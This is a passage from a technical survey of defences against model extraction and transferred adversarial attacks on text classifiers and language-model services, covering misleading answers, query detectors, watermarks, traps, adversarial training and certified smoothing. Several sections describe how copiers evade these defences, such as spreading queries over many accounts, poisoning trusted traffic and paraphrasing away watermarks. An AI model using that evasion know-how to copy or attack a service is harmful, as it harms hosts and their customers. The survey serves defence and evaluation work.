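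The strength of the distortion is also hard to set in practice. According to *Caliber* (2026), how much accuracy a copy loses from a given distortion depends on the architecture, so hosts have had to tune the strength by hand for each model. This is impractical for a company with hundreds of model variants. *Caliber* proposes a calibration that carries over between architectures.

### Answers chosen to mislead

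Adding random noise to a model's answers hurts customers about as much as it hurts someone trying to copy the model. Wallace and colleagues tried to do better by choosing, from several good answers, the one least useful for training a copy. Their service was a translator, which made this easier because a sentence has many acceptable translations.

The service first produces its normal translation and 100 alternatives. It discards every alternative whose BLEU score against the normal translation falls below a threshold. For each one left, it estimates the gradient, meaning the direction in which training on that translation would push a copy's weights. The host does not have the attacker's copy, so it uses ten saved versions of its own Transformer as stand-ins. If $g$ is the gradient from the normal translation and $\tilde g$ the gradient from an alternative, the service returns the alternative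 with the lowest

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g\cdot\tilde g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert},$$

the one that points training furthest from where the normal answer would. If the angle is smaller than average, the service returns its normal translation.

In the team's main example, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8, widening the gap between them from 0.1 to 1.1 points. The next table gives the defence's effect on similarity and on the nonsense attack, in which gibberish input still produces a hostile translation.

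| Lowest BLEU allowed against the normal translation | Similarity of copy and service | Transfer of nonsense attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Without copying, 11.5% of attacks transferred. Copying raised this to 38%, and the defence lowered it by 5.5 to 11 points, or 21% to 42% of the increase. At the threshold of 70, the copy resembled the service less than a second model trained on the same data with a different random seed did (53.5 against 62.1), yet more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. A host that monitored only how similar the copy's output was would overestimate its safety.

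The experiment also favoured the host, because the copies had the victim's architecture, settings and source sentences, which made the ten stand-ins good approximations of the attacker's model. Wallace and colleagues did not try the defence on a convolutional copy, or on an attacker who anticipates it. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the service must generate 100 translations of each sentence and run training calculations on them.

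A classifier has far less room to give misleading answers. If it returns only labels, every misleading answer is wrong. If it returns probabilities, it can distort those of the lower categories and keep the top one. *ADS-C* (2026) tests a method of this kind, antidistillation sampling, which originally changed a language model's word probabilities so that its text would be worse training material. In its plain form, the method did not work better on classifiers, even though a copy of a classifier trains on the whole list of probabilities and not just on one chosen word. This was because classifiers are overconfident. Weak distortion had no effect, and strong distortion gave too little protection for the harm it did to the answers. Presumably, when the top category has a probability of 0.999, the others are too small to distort much without putting the top label at risk.

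### Spotting the copier's queries

Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real queries from the fake ones used in their own attack. It took the victim's internal vectors and logits as input, and the service would return a random answer to any query it flagged. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake queries, it correctly classified 99.3% of MNLI sentence pairs and 98.8% of SQuAD questions. Although it was trained only on fakes based on Wikipedia, it was also at least 99% accurate when the fakes were random words. Accuracy fell to 87.4% when the fakes were real MNLI pairs with the words shuffled.

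The test used equal numbers of honest and copying queries, which makes the defence look better than it would be in service. If 100 of every 100,000 queries came from someone copying the model, and the 0.7% error rate were the same for both kinds, the service would catch 99 of the copier's queries but also give random answers to about 700 honest ones.

The larger weakness is that the classifier detects strange text, so an attacker can avoid detection by sending ordinary text. Krishna's team recommends the method only for tasks where real queries are hard to collect, such as those that use sentence pairs or questions about a passage. Film reviews and news stories are easy to collect, so the method would do little to protect a sentiment or topic service.

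They also tried a milder version, in which the victim model can answer "unanswerable". It did so for 97.2% of the random-word questions and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. The copy trained on the Wikipedia questions scored 64.3 F1 overall, against the victim's 80.4. An attacker can discard the "unanswerable" responses, but would then need almost five times as many Wikipedia queries to collect the same number of useful answers.

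#### Watching traffic in bulk

Newer work looks at many requests together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each request into a vector with a public sentence encoder and compare a window of 1,500 requests with a store of past traffic that the host trusts. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $k(x,y)$ as a similarity that is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones,

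$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs, $x$ and $x'$ come from the trusted traffic and $y$ and $y'$ from the new window. If both sets come from the same source, requests resemble each other across the sets as much as within them, and the result is near zero. The host sets the alarm level by comparing batches of trusted traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

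The team tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, including Krishna's Wikipedia queries and the sentences selected by *MeaeQ*. They also adapted older detectors to the same test. PRADA uses the distances between successive queries, SEAT detects pairs of very similar queries, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught, 5% attack traffic | Caught, 10% | Caught, 25% | Caught, all attack traffic |
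|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

PRADA was designed for image queries. Without adaptation, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

Five per cent is a lot of traffic for one copier. If a host serves a million texts a day and someone spreads the 112,000 queries for He's AG News copy over a month, those queries make up less than 0.4% of its traffic, a share the team did not test. The host would have to examine accounts or groups of accounts separately, which is why the campaigns of 2026 spread their queries over thousands of accounts.

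Attackers can also adapt to avoid detection. Liu, Guo and Dong let the *MeaeQ* attacker on SST-2 choose queries closer to normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method. Choosing these queries lowered the attacker's accuracy by about nine points and agreement by about eight, but this attacker was limited to Wikipedia sentences, and one with real film reviews would not need to make its queries look more normal.

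A patient attacker can also send attack traffic while the host is collecting its trusted traffic. When 5% of the trusted store came from the attack, windows of honest traffic set off the alarm 62.7% of the time. At 10% this rose to 93.9%, while windows with 10% attack traffic never set it off, because they matched the store.

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) tested three of these detectors on two attacks against a language model, in groups of 50 queries. The results depended heavily on the kind of queries each attack sent. One attack grows its queries from a few seed questions through templates and follow-ups. MMD and SEAT caught all of its groups, and PRADA caught none. The other attack draws on a fixed pool, four fifths of it ordinary chat requests. MMD caught none of its groups, while PRADA and SEAT caught one in twenty.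 This finding should carry over to classifiers because the detectors examine only the queries, so copiers who send the same kind of text as a service's customers should rarely be caught.

### Proving theft afterwards

A host that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Krishna and colleagues tested the simplest watermark, in which the service deliberately answers 0.1% of queries wrongly and keeps a list of them. A copy may memorise some of these wrong answers, so the host can later send the same queries to a suspect model and check for them.

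On MNLI this meant about 390 wrong answers. A copy trained without them gave the planted answer 2.8% of the time. A copy trained with them gave it 52.8% of the time after three passes over the data and 87.2% after ten. The copy's ordinary accuracy fell by only half a point after three passes. When the service returned only labels, the copy gave the planted answer 55.1% of the time after three passes and 94.6% after ten.

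Honest customers get one wrong answer in a thousand. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists further drawbacks. The host can't tell customers from copiers, so it has to store the wrong answers it gave to everyone and then send all of them to each suspect, often paying the suspect's price. Krishna's team names three ways a copier can remove the mark. The copier can train with a method that limits what the model remembers of any single example, retrain the copy on the answers to other queries, or return a random answer whenever a request exactly matches a training query.

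The host also has to query a copied model to detect its watermark. It can do this when a thief launches a rival service, but an attacker who builds a copy to find adversarial examples keeps it private, so watermarks don't protect against transfer attacks.

Other watermarks avoid wrong answers. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (2022) adds a small wave to the probability of one category, so that it rises and falls with a secret function of the input. A copy trained on these probabilities learns the same wave, which the host can look for at the known frequency. According to *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (2022), the method applies only to images, and only when the copy is trained on soft labels (probabilities). A host that has followed the advice to return only labels therefore can't use it, but can still plant wrong labels.

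A service that returns text can hide a mark in its choice of words. A simple version always prefers certain synonyms, but a copier can find these by comparing word frequencies with ordinary text. *CATER* makes the choice depend on grammar, for instance by writing "area" instead of "region" only after certain kinds of word, and balances the rules so that overall frequencies hardly change. The copier then has to search for odd choices within each grammatical context, and most contexts are too rare to judge. With $F$ grammatical labels, $K$ neighbouring positions and $N$ observed words, at least

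$$F^K - \frac{N}{m+1}$$

contexts occur $m$ times or fewer. Twenty labels and three positions make 8,000 contexts, and if the copier has seen 5,000 relevant words, at least 5,500 contexts occur at most once. A context seen once always looks as though it had a fixed rule, so the real rules are lost among thousands of false ones. The team reports that it could identify copies with a different architecture from the victim's.

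A copier may not need to find the rules because, as *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out, one can edit the marked text or dilute it with unmarked text before training.

### Ten defences on one benchmark

Liu, Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies had tested each defence on different models, data and budgets. It covers six extraction attacks, ten defences and two ways of rewriting the victim's answers before training. The defences are the three query detectors, three methods that make the victim's answers less useful for training, three watermarks and one test of whether a suspect model descends from the victim. In the defence trials, the victim was a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the copy started from a 7-billion-parameter version, and the attacker had 1,000 queries. These trials used at most three of the six attacks.

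The defences that spoil the answers had little effect. Across nine pairings of defence and attack, the largest drop in the copy's accuracy on a set of standard tests was 3.5 points, with antidistillation sampling against the attack that uses follow-up questions. In the other eight pairings, accuracy fell by no more than about a point or rose by up to 0.6 points.

The watermarks mostly failed to reach the copies. One left no trace in copies made by two of the three attacks. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (2023) introduced another, a wave in the word probabilities much like the cosine mark. Its signal was tiny in every copy, and weaker in one marked copy than in its unmarked counterpart. On the follow-up attack, the third watermark's detector gave odds of about 1 in 40 million that the copy's word choices were due to chance, but it gave nearly the same odds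 for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so a company relying on it would have detected a mark that was never there.

The descent test scores a suspect model by how often its answers to 508 test questions match the victim model's. It did worse than guessing, because the unrelated models tended to score higher than the copies.

In the rewriting trials, the attacker paraphrased the marked answers with another model or translated them into French and back, then trained on the result. This weakened one of the three marks. For that mark, it also lowered the copies' accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1% with paraphrasing and to 48.6% with back-translation. The team rightly adds that rewriting can only count as evasion if there was a signal to remove, and here there was hardly any.

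Little of this applies directly to a text classifier. A classifier returns a label, which has no wording to watermark or paraphrase. The watermarks' failure is still a warning, because planted signals need repetition and the attacker here had only 1,000 queries. Someone who solves for a frozen head with 1,536 answers would see only one or two of Krishna's planted errors.

### Leading the copier astray

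Knowledge Trap, the defence in Dai and Dong's *Let Them Steal* (2026), targets copiers who base each question on the previous answer. It gives each request a suspicion score calculated from its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to each answer. A copier who asks about the topic gets a true answer that names more obscure topics. The trap contains 1,500 such topics, each linked to three others, and learning them does not help with the tasks the copier cares about.

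With GPT-4.1 as the victim and 500 queries, the defence lowered the copy's average agreement over five medical, financial and legal tests from 44.0% to 37.8%. It flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. Distorting the answers instead lowered agreement only to 42.6% and reduced honest users' accuracy by 2.1%.

The defence was less effective when attackers spread their queries over several sessions. On medical questions, it normally lowered agreement by 8.2 points, but by only 3.9 when the attacker split the same 500 queries over five sessions and by 1.1, which is within the margin of error, over twenty. It had almost no effect on attackers who worked from a fixed list of questions. The published score also scales the session's length by the attacker's total budget, which a real host would have to guess.

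Those limits rule out the trap for most classifiers. The copiers in Krishna's and He's experiments chose every query in advance, and a classifier that returns only a label cannot include a tempting sentence in its reply. Splitting sessions is also much easier than anything the benchmark's attackers did, and a copier could use it against any defence that adds up signs of copying over time.

### Training on altered texts

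Every defence so far tries to spoil the copy or catch the copier. A host can instead make the classifier itself harder to fool, which helps against transferred examples and direct search alike. In adversarial training, the host looks for the worst alteration of each training text and trains on it with the correct label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

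Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $L$ is its error and $S(x)$ is the set of alterations that the host considers. The protection depends heavily on $S(x)$. If it contains only synonym swaps, the formula does not prepare the model for typos.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also notes that such training usually targets particular attacks, so researchers have to test whether it protects against others. For example, the detector of AI-written text in *Modeling the Attack* withstood typos and synonyms much better than paraphrasing. *destroR* (2025) applies adversarial training to Bangla text models and uses a wider set of alterations, including paraphrases and back-translations as well as word swaps.

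Typos are a good first choice of altered text for training a BERT service, because the transferred attack by He used only typos and readers usually agree on what a misspelled word means. Replacing words with synonyms is risky because it can change which label is correct, and the host would then be training its classifier on a wrong label.

No published test seems to have measured how much adversarial training lowers the rate at which attacks transfer from an extracted copy. He and colleagues tested only temperature and noise as defences. The effect is hard to predict, because an attacker would copy the hardened classifier and search for attacks that still work on the copy.

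### Guarantees against word substitution

Adversarial training gives no promise about attacks that the host did not think of. Randomized smoothing does, within limits. The service makes many versions of the incoming text with random words hidden or replaced, classifies each one and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) writes the smoothed classifier as

$$g(w) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big[f(T(w)) = c\big],$$

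where $T(w)$ is a random alteration of the text $w$. The guarantee, or certificate, comes from asking how far an attacker could lower the probability of the correct label. As *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, if it provably stays at 0.5 or more, that label remains the answer.

Consider the version that hides all but $k$ of a text's $n$ words. If an attacker replaces $r$ words, some random versions show none of them, and on those the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before. The share of such versions is $\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so the correct label is safe whenever its original probability $p$ satisfies

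$$p > \frac12 + 1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When a classifier sees 8 random words of a 40-word news story, guaranteeing its prediction against one replaced word requires it to name the right topic with probability $p$ above 0.70. Two replaced words require 0.86, three require 0.998, and no value of $p$ is enough for four. TextFooler changed about 22% of the words in an AG News story, which would be nine here. To cover nine, the service could show the classifier only two random words at a time, and the classifier would have to name the right topic from them more than 90% of the time.

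For the few words that it does cover, the certificate holds whatever surrogate the attacker used and whether the new word is a typo or a synonym, which no test of transfer can guarantee. It does not cover attacks that add words, such as the trigger phrases placed in front of a review. Methods that delete words at random suit those attacks better, and *AdaptDel* (2025) develops one with a variable deletion rate. With either kind of method, a service that classifies 1,000 versions of every text does 1,000 times the computing. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the unaltered text got the right label, and hiding most of the words tends to make a correct label less likely.

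### How a host can test its own service

Unlike outside researchers, a host can train a second copy of its own classifier and measure the base transfer rate. It also knows which encoder it uses, so it can simulate both an attacker who has identified the encoder and one who has guessed wrong. The table describes a test that would distinguish between causes that most published experiments do not separate.

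| What the host attacks | Attacker it represents | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Its own classifier, retrained with another random seed | Has the encoder and the training data | The base transfer rate |
| The same encoder, trained on the service's answers | Has identified the encoder and copied the service | The danger from a matched copy |
| The same encoder, trained on public texts and labels | Has identified the encoder but sent no queries | How much of that danger comes from the encoder alone |
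| Several other model families, each trained on the service's answers | Copied the service but guessed the encoder wrong | The protection from hiding the encoder |
| Several families together, with up to ten versions of each text | Doesn't know the encoder and hedges | The same protection against a better attacker |
| The service itself, through its public interface | Has no surrogate | The classifier's own robustness |

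Surrogates should come from several model families, because transfer in He's experiments depended heavily on which models were paired. Some should tokenize text differently from the service's encoder, since tokenization made the largest difference in Yuan's pool of 63 classifiers. This test follows *SEP-Attack*, in which Liu and colleagues gave the attacker ten attempts per text. A host that simulates only one attempt per text will get a lower and less realistic attack success rate.

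The way a trial counts successful attacks matters as much as the choice of surrogates. The host should leave out texts that the service already misclassified, and have people check that a sample of the successfully altered texts still deserve their original labels. It should use the same limit on changed words for every surrogate, because otherwise the texts that fool the more resistant surrogates will be more heavily altered. With 1,000 texts, the uncertainty is about three percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect the effect of hiding probabilities in He's experiments but not the difference between two similar encoders. Training each surrogate with several random seeds would show whether the smaller gaps exceed the variation between training runs.

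The best remedy depends on the results of these comparisons. If the matched copy succeeds far more often than the mismatched ones, keeping the encoder secret is worth some effort, though a frozen encoder is hard to hide. If a surrogate trained on public data does nearly as well as the copy, restricting queries or distorting answers will achieve little, and the host should consider a different encoder or a privately pretrained one. If direct search through the interface succeeds on most texts, as it did on nearly every commercial service in the *TextBugger* tests, the classifier needs hardening before any other defence is worthwhile.
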